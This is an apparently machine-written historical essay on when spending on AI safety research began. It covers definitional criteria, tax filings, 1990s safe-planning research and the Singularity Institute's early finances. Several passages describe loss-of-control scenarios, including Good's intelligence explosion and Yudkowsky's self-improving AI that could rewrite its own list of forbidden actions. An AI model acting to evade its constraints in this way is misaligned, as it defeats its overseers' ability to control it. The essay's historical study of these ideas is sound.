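# When spending on AI safety research began, and how to date the start of the field

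## What has to be decided before the start can be dated

AI safety research is work on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Foundations, governments, private donors and AI companies all pay for it. By the count in *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compares the field's funding with its publications, government funding passed philanthropic funding around 2023. There is no agreed date for when spending on the field began. Candidates include public grants in the United States and Britain in the 1980s, the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, in 2000, and a grant competition that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another non-profit, ran in 2015.

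Some of that thirty-year spread is due to missing records, but much of it arises because "AI safety", "research", "spending" and "field" each have more than one ordinary meaning. Two historians can both have the facts right and still choose dates decades apart. One may take AI safety to mean preventing human extinction, and require a documented grant as evidence of spending. The other may take it to mean engineering checks on a program that advises doctors, and accept salaries in a university budget.

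### Two senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety is work meant to prevent very capable AI systems from causing catastrophes, up to and including human extinction. In the broad sense, it is any work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, including the safety engineering of ordinary AI systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call these the Catastrophic Conception and the Safety Conception, and find no consensus in practice about which topics belong. They favour the broad sense, but their evidence is that many researchers who endorse a broad definition work with a narrow one and treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They also hold that the narrow usage is as old as the phrase "AI safety". A historian who follows usage will therefore tend to use the narrow sense. Their argument for the broad sense concerns which concept would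 be best to have now, so it doesn't show what anyone in 1990 thought they were funding.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes the historical case for the broad sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data rather than extinction. They see the literature as a natural extension of older safety work in fields such as aviation and control engineering. This suggests continuity of aims and methods but doesn't give a starting date. Their selection rules also show that the broad sense needs a boundary. They left out papers tied to one very particular application, and a historian who did the same would exclude much of the safety engineering done on single systems.

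Broad definitions also differ from one another. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits AI safety to unintended harm, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini include deliberate harm done with AI, such as terrorism. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, defined by its methods. That view would exclude theoretical arguments about superintelligent machines, and therefore much of what the earliest narrow-sense organisations produced.

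### Five criteria

Five separate decisions settle whether a given sum of money counts. The division is a working one, not a standard scheme from the literature.

The scope criterion specifies which harms and which kinds of system the work must concern. Setting it includes choosing between the narrow and broad senses.

Under the purpose criterion, money counts only if safety was the stated aim of the organisation or the grant at the time. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early attempt to total the field's budgets, applies a test of this kind. It covers projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety, or that people in the field pointed out, and omits work on verification and control that researchers did for other reasons. The test is fairly easy to apply, but it can include one engineer's work and exclude another's even when both produce the same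 result.

The activity criterion separates research from events, outreach, administration and building AI. Totals for "AI safety spending" often include more than research. AI Impacts, for example, treats outreach and rationality training as functions within the field, so its totals are not for research alone.

The payment criterion requires a dated payment that a reader can trace in a tax filing, budget or grant record. It excludes volunteers and is hard to apply to companies. AI Impacts had no payroll records for safety researchers in industry, so it estimated their time from conversations and multiplied by about $300,000 per person.

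Recognition, meaning that several groups saw themselves and were seen by others as working in one field, is the hardest of the five criteria to apply. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the narrow-sense community, dates that community's formation from the early 2000s. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, write that AI safety and AI ethics were "substantially formalized from the mid-2010s". These dates are a decade or more apart but compatible, because a community of people who share ideas can exist long before an established research area does.

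Even now, AI safety in the broad sense may not be a single field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The split is less clean than that figure suggests, because 51% of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record by the study's keyword scoring.

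### An invented example

A hypothetical institute spends $100,000 in its first year, 30% of it on research into the safe design of AI and the rest on building AI. In its fifth year, it declares that its purpose is safety.

| Criterion | Date of the start | Amount counted from the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Year 1 | $30,000 |
| Purpose | Year 5 | $0 |
| Activity | Year 1 | $30,000 |
| Payment | Year 1, if a record survives | $100,000 |
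| Recognition | None from this institute alone | $0 |

Each line depends on an assumption. The $30,000 under scope holds for the broad sense. For the narrow sense, it holds only if the safe-design work concerned very capable systems; otherwise the figure is zero. The $30,000 under activity would fall to $25,000 if $5,000 of it had paid for a public workshop. The payment line shows the full $100,000 because a tax return would normally confirm the total but not how it was split. Nothing counts under recognition until other groups exist and somebody treats them all as colleagues.

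The purpose criterion excludes $30,000 of real safety research in year one, but from year five it counts the institute's whole budget, even if half the staff are still building AI. Combining criteria helps. Someone who requires scope, activity and payment together would date the start to year one and count $30,000, but would need a document that breaks the spending down.

### What each kind of record can show

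For American non-profits the main source is Form 990, the yearly public return in which a tax-exempt organisation reports its income and spending. It is good evidence of totals and dates, but much weaker evidence of how the money was used. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require charities to divide expenses among programme services, management and fundraising. An organisation whose accounts do not already do this may use "any reasonable method". Programme services include anything that furthers the organisation's exempt purpose, which can include publishing a magazine or lobbying, so a conference and a research salary can be reported in the same column. A written account of the year's accomplishments may help to separate them. Donor details are often missing because the law lets most filers withhold certain contributor information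 from the public.

Small and foreign organisations may not have filed a Form 990. In 1991, a group had to file only if its annual gross receipts were normally above $25,000, according to the IRS (1991) instructions. A research group inside a British university, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, has no Form 990 of its own.

Even a well-documented case has gaps. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, was founded in 2000, but its entry in ProPublica's database of non-profit filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists returns only from 2001 onwards. The list doesn't show whether the institute filed nothing for 2000 or a copy never reached the database. Extracted figures begin only in 2010, so for earlier years a researcher has to open the documents one by one.

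The form can also mislead readers about an organisation's original purpose. According to the history on MIRI's website, its founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to safety later. But MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the formation year 2000 on the same page as a mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", so anyone with only that page would date the safety purpose to 2000.

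Grant databases are better evidence of motive, since a funder may publish its reasons. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the foundation that became the largest private funder of AI safety, explained one grant to MIRI partly by an outside expert's very positive review of "logical induction", a piece of MIRI's mathematical research, and partly by MIRI's thoughtfulness and history of work in the area. Those are judgements about an organisation and do not show which research the money paid for. Databases also make the start look later, because they cover only the years and funders for which somebody kept and published entries.

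A grant's date is also a poor guide to when the work began. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that funding and research "almost never arrive together". Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, funding came before publications.

Acknowledgements in papers can link a named funder to a particular piece of research, but they rarely state an amount. The paper may appear years after the payment, and the thanks may be for a salary, a travel grant or a useful conversation.

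Founding statements are the best evidence for the purpose criterion, provided the copy dates from the founding and not from a later rewrite. But they record intentions, and an organisation can announce a research programme and never find the money for it. People looking back can supply motives and events that nobody wrote down at the time, but they blur dates and often have a stake in the answer. For example, MIRI's website places its founder's realisation that there was a safety problem in an entry headed "2000-2003", which is precise enough for a general history but not for deciding whether a payment made in 2001 was for safety.

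### Money pledged, awarded, received and spent

A single gift can have four dates: when a donor pledges the money, perhaps before choosing any recipient; when a funder awards it, naming a recipient and a sum; when the recipient receives it, possibly in instalments; and when the recipient spends it on salaries and bills.

Pledges are the least reliable of these as evidence of research. The Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, committed large sums to AI safety and related causes in 2022, but dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year. A total based on its announcements may include money that nobody received.

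Awards are firmer evidence of spending, but they can still come before the work. AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work was done. For the grants that FLI awarded in 2015, it assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, partly because university bureaucracies take months to pass money on. On this schedule, spending from those grants began a year after the awards. The schedule is an estimate from aggregate data and will be wrong for individual projects.

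An organisation's income and spending can differ widely. ProPublica's figures for MIRI show revenue of $25.6 million in 2021 against expenses of $6.8 million. In each of the next three years, MIRI took in less than $2 million and spent more than $5 million. Measured by income, its activity collapsed after 2021, even though its spending held fairly steady. The accounting method also determines the year in which a return reports an item. An organisation generally records income when the money arrives if it uses cash accounting, or when it becomes entitled to the money if it uses accrual accounting.

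Money that passes through several organisations can easily be double counted. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI strategy centre at FHI that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded through FLI. Adding up the announcements of all three funders would count some of the same dollars twice. AI Impacts listed the centre once, under FHI, and acknowledged that it might have missed other such cases.

### Why the date matters

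Growth rates depend heavily on the base. Suppose the imaginary institute spends $200,000 in year five, all of it on safety research. Its safety spending grew by about 61% a year if the year-one figure is $30,000, but by only about 19% if it is $100,000. If the count starts in year five, there is no growth rate yet. Real totals have the same problem. AI Impacts begins its series in 2014 with $1.75 million, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI, and reaches about $6.6 million in 2016, so the field appears to have almost quadrupled in two years. If it had counted the FLI grants when FLI awarded them, part of the rise would have moved from 2016 to 2015.

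Claims that AI safety is neglected also depend on how broadly the field is defined. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which uses the narrow sense, cites an estimate of about $40 million in 2019 funding from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. The definition used to date the field also determines what counts toward these totals, even though a total for a single year doesn't depend on the starting date itself. Someone who dates AI safety from the engineering grants of the 1980s therefore cannot leave out today's engineering when claiming that the subject is neglected.

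Who founded the field is also disputed. MIRI claims to have been the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligent AI with human values as a technical problem. That narrow claim could be true even if engineers elsewhere had already spent years, and public money, on the safety of ordinary AI systems. Who came first matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the boundaries of a discipline affect who counts as an expert in it and whom governments consult.

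## Warnings and publicly funded safety work before 2000

In the early 1950s, mathematicians began to warn that people might lose control of thinking machines, but there is no sign that anyone paid them to study the danger. By the 1990s, public bodies in the United States and Britain were paying for research on how to stop AI programs from doing harm. These researchers were worried about deleted files and unsafe medical advice rather than superintelligence.

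### The warnings

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied control and communication in machines and animals, argued in a May 1960 article that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell cited the article in 2016 as a clear statement of a problem that "we still have not solved".

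I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, published the best-known of these arguments in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes this condition in full. Much of what people now call AI safety in the narrow sense is an attempt to meet it.

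In 1970 Good hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications of such machines and the safeguards against them, and he argued for an association devoted to the subject. This is the closest any of these early texts comes to a request for resources, though the request was for discussion rather than research. Nobody set up such an association in the 1970s. In 1982 Good sketched a machine that would derive general theories of ethics from many examples of behaviour that people call ethical. This could have started a research project, but there is no sign that anyone funded it.

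Turing and Wiener held university posts, at Manchester and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so in a loose sense they were paid while they wrote. But a salary covers a person's whole job. If salaries counted, spending on AI safety would begin in 1951 with a small part of Turing's pay, and the totals would have to include every professor who ever remarked on dangerous machines. The activity and payment criteria together exclude the warnings, unless a grant or post turns up that had the dangers of AI as its subject. Burden et al. also start late, but because they consider most thought on the subject before 2000 "extremely speculative". They date formal work on preventing extinction-level risks from AI to the 2000s.

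### The Foresight and Extropy Institutes

Two American non-profits brought together people who took these ideas seriously. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. Its money went to nanotechnology, not to research on AI risk. In the 1990s it ran several programmes to fund nanotechnology developers, and in 1993 it created a prize for the field. It also offered $250,000 to whoever first built both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale circuit for adding numbers.

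Foresight was founded in 1986 and now lists AI safety among its fields, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it has funded AI safety since 1986. MIRI's recent tax return could lead to the same mistake. Foresight's direct link to the later field is that it hosted the May 2000 gathering where the idea for the Singularity Institute came up.

The Extropy Institute, which dates from 1991, was closer to what Good had asked for. It promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and its mailing list regularly discussed superintelligent machines. Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all later became prominent in debates about AI risk, took part. In 1998, Hanson asked Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on an essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued in 1993 that smarter-than-human machines might cause human extinction.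 Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied, and the argument moved to the mailing list. As far as anyone has shown, the participants were unpaid. Running a mailing list may help a community form, which bears on the recognition criterion, but it doesn't count as funding research.

### Weld and Etzioni's constraints on planners

Funded research is easier to find in computer science departments. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), subtitled "a call to arms", Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington took up the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. In the paper's two scenarios, agents carry out their orders but cause harm that the orders didn't rule out. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway,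 and a software agent told to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

Their method applies to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. The user gives the planner constraints along with the goal. The stricter kind, dont-disturb(C), forbids any action that makes the condition C false. Write W₀ for the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ for its state after the jth action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and for everything that C applies to:

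if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

A dont-disturb constraint forbids the agent to make things worse but doesn't require it to fix what was already wrong. If the rule is that nobody else may read a certain person's files, and one of them is readable at the start, the agent can leave it that way. Dont-disturb constraints therefore can't contradict each other, because a plan that does nothing satisfies all of them.

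A milder constraint, restore(C), requires only that C be true again when the plan ends. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail to search it must compress the mail again afterwards. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over restore constraints. So an agent will disobey an order if carrying it out would violate a dont-disturb constraint, but it will carry out an order even if it can't restore C afterwards.

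In the disk-space case, suppose the constraint requires every file to exist on the disk or have a copy on tape. The user wants more free space, and the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no copy.

| State of the world | On disk? | On tape? | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | Met |
| Plan A: delete the file | No | No | Broken |
| Plan B, step 1: copy the file to tape | Yes | Yes | Met |
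| Plan B, step 2: delete the file | No | Yes | Met |

The planner gets from plan A to plan B by comparing each effect of a proposed action with each constraint and working out when the two would conflict. Deleting paper.tex breaks the constraint if there is no tape copy. Weld and Etzioni allow four responses. The planner can disavow the problem if the effect was already true at the start, but here the file still existed. If the action is harmful only in certain circumstances, the planner can confront the problem by preventing those circumstances, but deletion always removes the file. It can evade the harm by removing the conflict, here by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another way to free space. If there isn't one, the agent turns down the request.

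Each comparison is fast, since the time it takes grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The whole search can still be slow, because ruling out actions may force the planner to look much further for a safe plan, or to search forever. The guarantee also holds only if the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects that the planner predicts. None of these assumptions would hold for a robot on a real highway. Weld and Etzioni say that their work "raises more questions than it answers", and that these assumptions are the most important thing to weaken.

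According to the paper's acknowledgements, the research was partly funded by the University of Washington's Royalty Research Fund, two grants from the Office of Naval Research, and three from the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of basic research outside medicine. The acknowledgements give grant numbers but no amounts. The leading digits appear to be years, and if so, the awards date from 1989 to 1993. The oldest grant would then predate the paper by five years, so it is unlikely to have been awarded for work on Asimov's law. It probably supported research on planning more generally. The total value of the five grants would therefore overstate spending on safety, perhaps by a lot.

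### Safe medical decisions in Britain

In Britain, John Fox and Subrata Das worked on making medical decision programs safe, in research that led to their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). Fox worked at a charity, the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, but the state also supported the research. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported on a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) under a British research council's Safety Critical Systems Initiative. The project used the charity's theories of decision-making and argument to design programs that would reason about goals and weigh the arguments for and against each decision. The charity planned to apply it in cancer care, where the danger was a bad decision about a patient. A doctor can check a list of arguments more easily than a bare recommendation, which is one reason to count this as safety work as well as medical computing.

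The evidence of a safety purpose is stronger for RED than for the American grants, because RED's funding programme had safety in its name. The evidence about its activity is weaker. The project aimed to build and test prototype tools and then turn them into applications for commerce, industry and public services, so some of the money paid for building AI. The *Tech Monitor* report doesn't give an amount or show how the project divided its budget between safety and development. Even under the broad sense, only part of the project might count, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's rule against papers tied to one very particular application would probably exclude the cancer program and keep the general tools.

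### Gordon's learning agents

Weld and Etzioni's planner checks a plan before it is used. That isn't enough for an agent that keeps learning, because it may later follow a different plan. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, published in 2000 (though an online repository lists it under 2011), addresses this problem. Gordon worked at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington and presented the paper as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

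Gordon represents an agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that show which actions lead from one state to another. Before releasing the agent, a designer runs a model checker, a program that goes through every state the plan can reach and tests whether a rule always holds. Her running example is a lander on another planet with two rovers, where a typical rule is that a rover must never deliver data while the lander is transmitting to Earth.

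When learning changes the plan, the agent has to check it again, and a full check can take too long. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 (45³) joint states. Gordon solves this by working out in advance what each kind of learning step could break. A step that only removes permitted actions can't break a rule that every permitted sequence already obeyed, so it needs no new check. A step that adds an action does need a check, but sometimes only of the added action. For example, if the rule is "never do e" and learning adds action c as a new way to move between two states that action a already connects, the agent only has to confirm that c is not e.

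Gordon tested the methods on randomly generated plans, with 30 runs for each. For rules of the form "if p happens, q must follow", a full check of the 45-state plans took about 2,871 seconds on average. The fastest shortcut took about six millionths of a second, which is nearly half a billion times faster, but half of its verdicts were wrong at that size, and a third were wrong at 25 states. All of these errors were false alarms, in which the shortcut rejected a harmless change. Gordon proved that it would never accept a change that broke the rule.

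Most of the harms Gordon had in mind were modest, such as deleting a user's file or exceeding the limits of a space mission, but one was larger. In 1991, AT&T tried to ease an electricity shortage in New York by connecting its generators to the local grid. By her account, this cut off AT&T's own power, brought down communications and stopped air travel nationwide. She expected software agents to run such networks in future. This example is the closest any of the three candidates comes to catastrophe, though people caused the 1991 breakdown and it did not threaten human survival.

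The Navy appears to have supported the work by employing Gordon, not through a grant. Her affiliation shows who paid her salary, but not how much the project cost. According to MIRI, the laboratory that employed her gave the paper a research publication award in 2001, so it evidently valued the result. The central idea goes back to a paper she published in 1998, so at least part of the work predates the Singularity Institute.

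Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, are another place to look for early spending. Engineers checked their rules for contradictions and gaps. But a program can be free of contradictions and still give dangerous advice, so to count this work as safety spending, a historian would need an award with a date, a sum and a stated concern about harm. The scope criterion is also hard to apply here. Gordon mentions a model checker that found an error in a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes. The error would have made the shaking worse, so finding it may have saved lives, but few people would call that system AI.

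### Whether this work belongs to the field

| Criterion | Weld and Etzioni | RED | Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, narrow sense | No | No | No |
| Scope, broad sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | Clear in the paper, unknown for the grants | Clear from the funding programme | Clear in the paper, unknown for the laboratory's budget |
| Activity | Research | Research and building AI | Research |
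| Payment | Grants identified, no amount | Programme identified, no amount | Employer identified, no amount |
| Recognition | Among agent researchers | Not established | Among agent researchers |

The case for counting this work is that it addressed a real problem and somebody paid for it. The problem also overlaps with the older warnings. In 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that when we leave the choice of means to our servants, we risk finding out too late that they have misinterpreted our goals. An agent that meets a disk-space target by deleting someone's only copy of a paper is a small example of this. Weld and Etzioni also thought in 1994 that the problem would become more pressing as machines grew more powerful and autonomous.

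However, none of the three projects dealt with a machine more intelligent than its makers. A dont-disturb constraint works if the user can say what counts as harm and the planner obeys, and neither is safe to assume of a superintelligence. The approaches also differ. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, a numerical ranking of possible states of the world, but decided against it mainly because the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Burden et al. describe the narrow-sense work of the 2000s as based on that model, an agent that maximises expected value. The later researchers were asking what would go wrong with such an agent.

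The citations support the idea of a break, at least at first. Weld and Etzioni's reference list includes Asimov's story and an engineering survey of software safety, but neither Wiener nor Good. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long work on making a superintelligence safe, cited neither Weld and Etzioni nor Gordon. In January 2006 he still wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on his topic to cite. He may have meant that nobody had dealt with superintelligence the way he wanted, but either way he wasn't building on the planning research.

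The planning research had successors. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) replied to Weld and Etzioni, and a 2009 volume on safety and security in multi-agent systems reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper. In an interview with MIRI, Gordon (by then Spears) traced further work to groups at NASA's Ames Research Center, the research institute SRI and the University of Southern California. She dated the first paper she knew of from Tambe's group in California to 2006, but his reply to Weld and Etzioni had appeared five years earlier.

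That interview is also evidence of contact between the two traditions. MIRI credited Spears with having "pioneered the field of safe adaptive agents", and she had served in 2008 and 2009 on an expert panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers. The contact came years after both lines of work had started, so it can't show that one grew out of the other, but it does indicate that they did not stay completely separate.

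Timelines Wiki has no entry for Weld and Etzioni or for Gordon, and describes 1950 to 2000 as a period of scientific speculation and fiction. This is weak evidence against counting them, because the compilers set out to collect important speculation and fiction for the years before 2000, and a paper on planning algorithms is neither.

The candidates' lack of influence on later groups matters for the recognition criterion, but not for whether anyone spent money. The more serious objection is that none of the three addressed superintelligence, which rules them out as AI safety research in the narrow sense. They still count in the broad sense, and Weld and Etzioni's paper shows that public money was funding such research by 1994.

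Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper doesn't show that spending on AI safety research began that year. They asked how the safety of agents relates to software safety in general, and the survey they cited on that subject, by Nancy Leveson, dates from 1986. If their paper counts because it tries to prevent ordinary accidents, earlier safety work on AI programs must count too. In this broad sense, spending began no later than 1994, and older grant records could move the start back by years.

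## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2005

The public money behind Weld and Etzioni, RED and Gordon paid for work on ordinary software. The Singularity Institute was concerned from the start with machines more intelligent than people, so it is the first serious candidate for the start of spending in the narrow sense. But its founders wanted to build such a machine as well as make it safe. The institute's spending on AI safety began in 2000, in 2005 or some time between, depending on how a historian treats that ambition.

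### The founding

On 1 January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer on AI with no formal education beyond high school, published *The Plan to Singularity*. He and his associates used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, and he planned to bring it about through AI. He set 2010 as the target date and argued that 2005 would be better. He also described who would be needed to get started and how much it would cost.

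The Foresight Institute held a gathering in May 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his long essay on designing a smarter-than-human machine, for the event. There he talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation. On 27 July the three incorporated the Singularity Institute in the state of Georgia. Atkins and Stoeckel, who later took the name Sabine Atkins, provided the first funding, and Yudkowsky began to work on AI full time.

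The amount the Atkinses gave has not been established. They probably covered most of the early costs, because the institute did not take public donations for its first eight months. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, announced on 8 April 2001 that the institute had become a public charity and was now accepting them. An early page from its website, quoted by Timelines Wiki, describes the institute as "funded solely by individual donors", so no foundation, company or government was paying for the work when that page went up.

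### Income and spending

The institute filed a tax return for 2000, although ProPublica's list starts with 2001. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a return for every year from 2000 onwards, and Timelines Wiki quotes from the 2000 return, a Form 990-EZ.

The institute filed Form 990-EZ, a short version of Form 990, for 2000, 2002, 2003 and 2004. In those years the IRS allowed the short form only for organisations with gross receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000, so the institute took in less than $100,000 in each of them. It filed the full form for 2005.

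Much of what is known about the contents of the returns comes from *SIAI* (2011). Its writer, who had no connection with the institute, read the 2002 to 2009 returns while deciding whether to donate, but had no data for 2000 or 2001.

| Year | Return | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Form 990-EZ | Receipts under $100,000; spending not established |
| 2001 | Filed, type not established | Neither income nor spending established |
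| 2002 | Form 990-EZ | Receipts under $100,000; research grant to Yudkowsky, amount not established |
| 2003 | Form 990-EZ | Receipts under $100,000; research grant to Yudkowsky, amount not established |
| 2004 | Form 990-EZ | Receipts under $100,000; research grant to Yudkowsky, amount not established; about $32,450 in hand at the end of the year |
| 2005 | Form 990 | Income of at least $132,834; research grant to Yudkowsky, amount not established; about $72,000 spent on programmes |

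The income figure for 2005 is deduced from the institute's returns. The 2005 return implies that the institute's balance rose from $32,450 to $165,284 during the year, so its income exceeded its listed expenses by $132,834. Its income was therefore at least that much, which is at least a third more than in 2004. The 2006 return, however, opens with a balance of $95,105. The gap of $70,179 is close to the $72,000 that the institute reported elsewhere on the 2005 form as the cost of its programmes, so it probably left most of those costs out of its listed expenses. That mistake affects the closing balance but not the minimum for income. Some of the increase over 2004 may have come in the last days of December, when a fundraiser began in which the investor Peter Thiel matched other people's gifts.

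From 2002 to 2005, the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants rather than a salary. *SIAI* lists the grants for 2002 to 2004 as funding "work relevant to Artificial Intelligence", which could mean safety research, designs for a more powerful AI, or both. According to the returns, no public funds went into these grants, since Yudkowsky was an officer of the institute. If "public funds" means donations from the general public, then the Atkinses or other insiders probably paid for his work.

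In 2004, however, the institute asked the public to fund research on AI safety. Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, announced an appeal for $10,000 in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson 2004). Larger donors would match this to make $20,000. All of the money would go towards "a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky" while he continued his research on making AI safe. The appeal had not yet opened by May, but one donor, Jason Joachim, had already pledged $2,000 of the matching money. Although this money was only pledged, the appeal is the clearest evidence from these years that the institute was raising money specifically for safety research.

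Emerson also published the donations for March and April 2004. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala $1,200 and two other donors $200 each. Five monthly donors gave between $10 and $150 each, for a total of $280 a month. If all five paid in both months, the institute received $9,160, about three-quarters of it from Evans. At that rate it would have raised about $55,000 in a year, or about $13,000 without Evans.

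Not all of the institute's work was research. In July 2001 it started developing Flare, a programming language meant to help people create a superhuman AI, and it cancelled the project in 2003. In 2004 it sponsored a transhumanist conference and prepared a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" for the release of the film *I, Robot*. The site was meant to make people question whether Asimov's laws of robotics would produce a moral machine. Volunteers did much of this work, so it may have cost very little. Under the activity criterion, neither the conference nor the website counts as research, and Flare counts as building AI.

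### Accounts of the first purpose

By 2012, the institute's management remembered the conversation at the Foresight gathering as being about an organisation specialising in AI safety. According to the history on MIRI's website, however, the founders wanted faster progress and turned to safety only later. Burden et al. take a position between these two, that the institute's mission was to build safe advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. They write that it later turned from building AI to the safety problems that advanced AI would pose, though they find it unclear exactly when.

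Old copies of Wikipedia's article on the institute match Burden et al. most closely. A copy from November 2005, *Yudkowsky* (2005), describes the goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and turning it into software. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent system designed to act reliably for human benefit. A copy from April 2011, *Singularity Institute* (2011), gives the purpose at the founding as "to develop safe artificial intelligence software".

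Documents from the period are better evidence than any of these accounts.

| Date | Document | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky's plan, before the institute existed | Bring about the Singularity by 2010 or sooner |
| Tax year 2000 | The institute's return | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| April 2001 | Announcement on Foresight's website | Build the first smarter-than-human AI; study Friendly AI and promote it to other projects |
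| May 2004 | The institute's bulletin | Build a Friendly AI, once there is proof that the result will be good for humanity |

The January plan supports the view that Yudkowsky wanted speed, but he wrote it seven months before there was an institute. In September 2000 he marked large parts of it obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because "Coding a Transhuman AI" had changed his strategy for building AI. His explanation doesn't suggest that he had become more worried about safety.

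The statement of purpose in the institute's 2000 return includes the word "Friendly". This is good evidence that safety was the institute's aim in 2001, but weaker evidence of what the founders agreed in July 2000. Organisations complete a return after the year it covers has ended, so the institute chose that wording in 2001 or later, when Yudkowsky may already have been writing *Creating Friendly AI*. However, he had already discussed friendly superintelligence in the 2000 versions of "Coding a Transhuman AI", so the idea was not new in 2001.

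In April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI, which is an AI that can understand and modify itself, and so repeatedly make itself more intelligent. He listed Friendly AI among the subjects the institute was analysing, so in this text safety is one part of a project to build AI.

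In 2004 the institute still wanted to speed up AI development as well as make AI safe. It wrote in its bulletin that people should accelerate the development of AI to accelerate the Singularity, and make sure that the AI is Friendly to protect it. Burden et al. therefore describe the institute better than the two simpler accounts, each of which leaves out half of what the founders were trying to do.

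### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001 and the full version on 15 June. In a notice on Foresight's website, he called it the first specific proposal for design features that would produce a benevolent AI. Weld and Etzioni had already published a specific proposal for making software agents avoid harm, but Yudkowsky was concerned with a system that could rewrite itself, which their planner could not do.

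Burden et al. quote what Yudkowsky called his default scenario, in which an AI that can improve itself becomes superintelligent so quickly that it has, at least potentially, almost unlimited physical power over the world. Nobody can rely on overpowering it afterwards, so the outcome depends on its goals. A list of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard because the AI can rewrite its own program, including the list.

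Yudkowsky's solution was to make Friendliness the AI's main goal while treating the AI's idea of Friendliness as incomplete. The AI would start with a rough notion of what its programmers were aiming at and refine it from experience using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. He called this "external reference semantics", meaning that the goal refers to something outside the AI, which the AI may have misunderstood.

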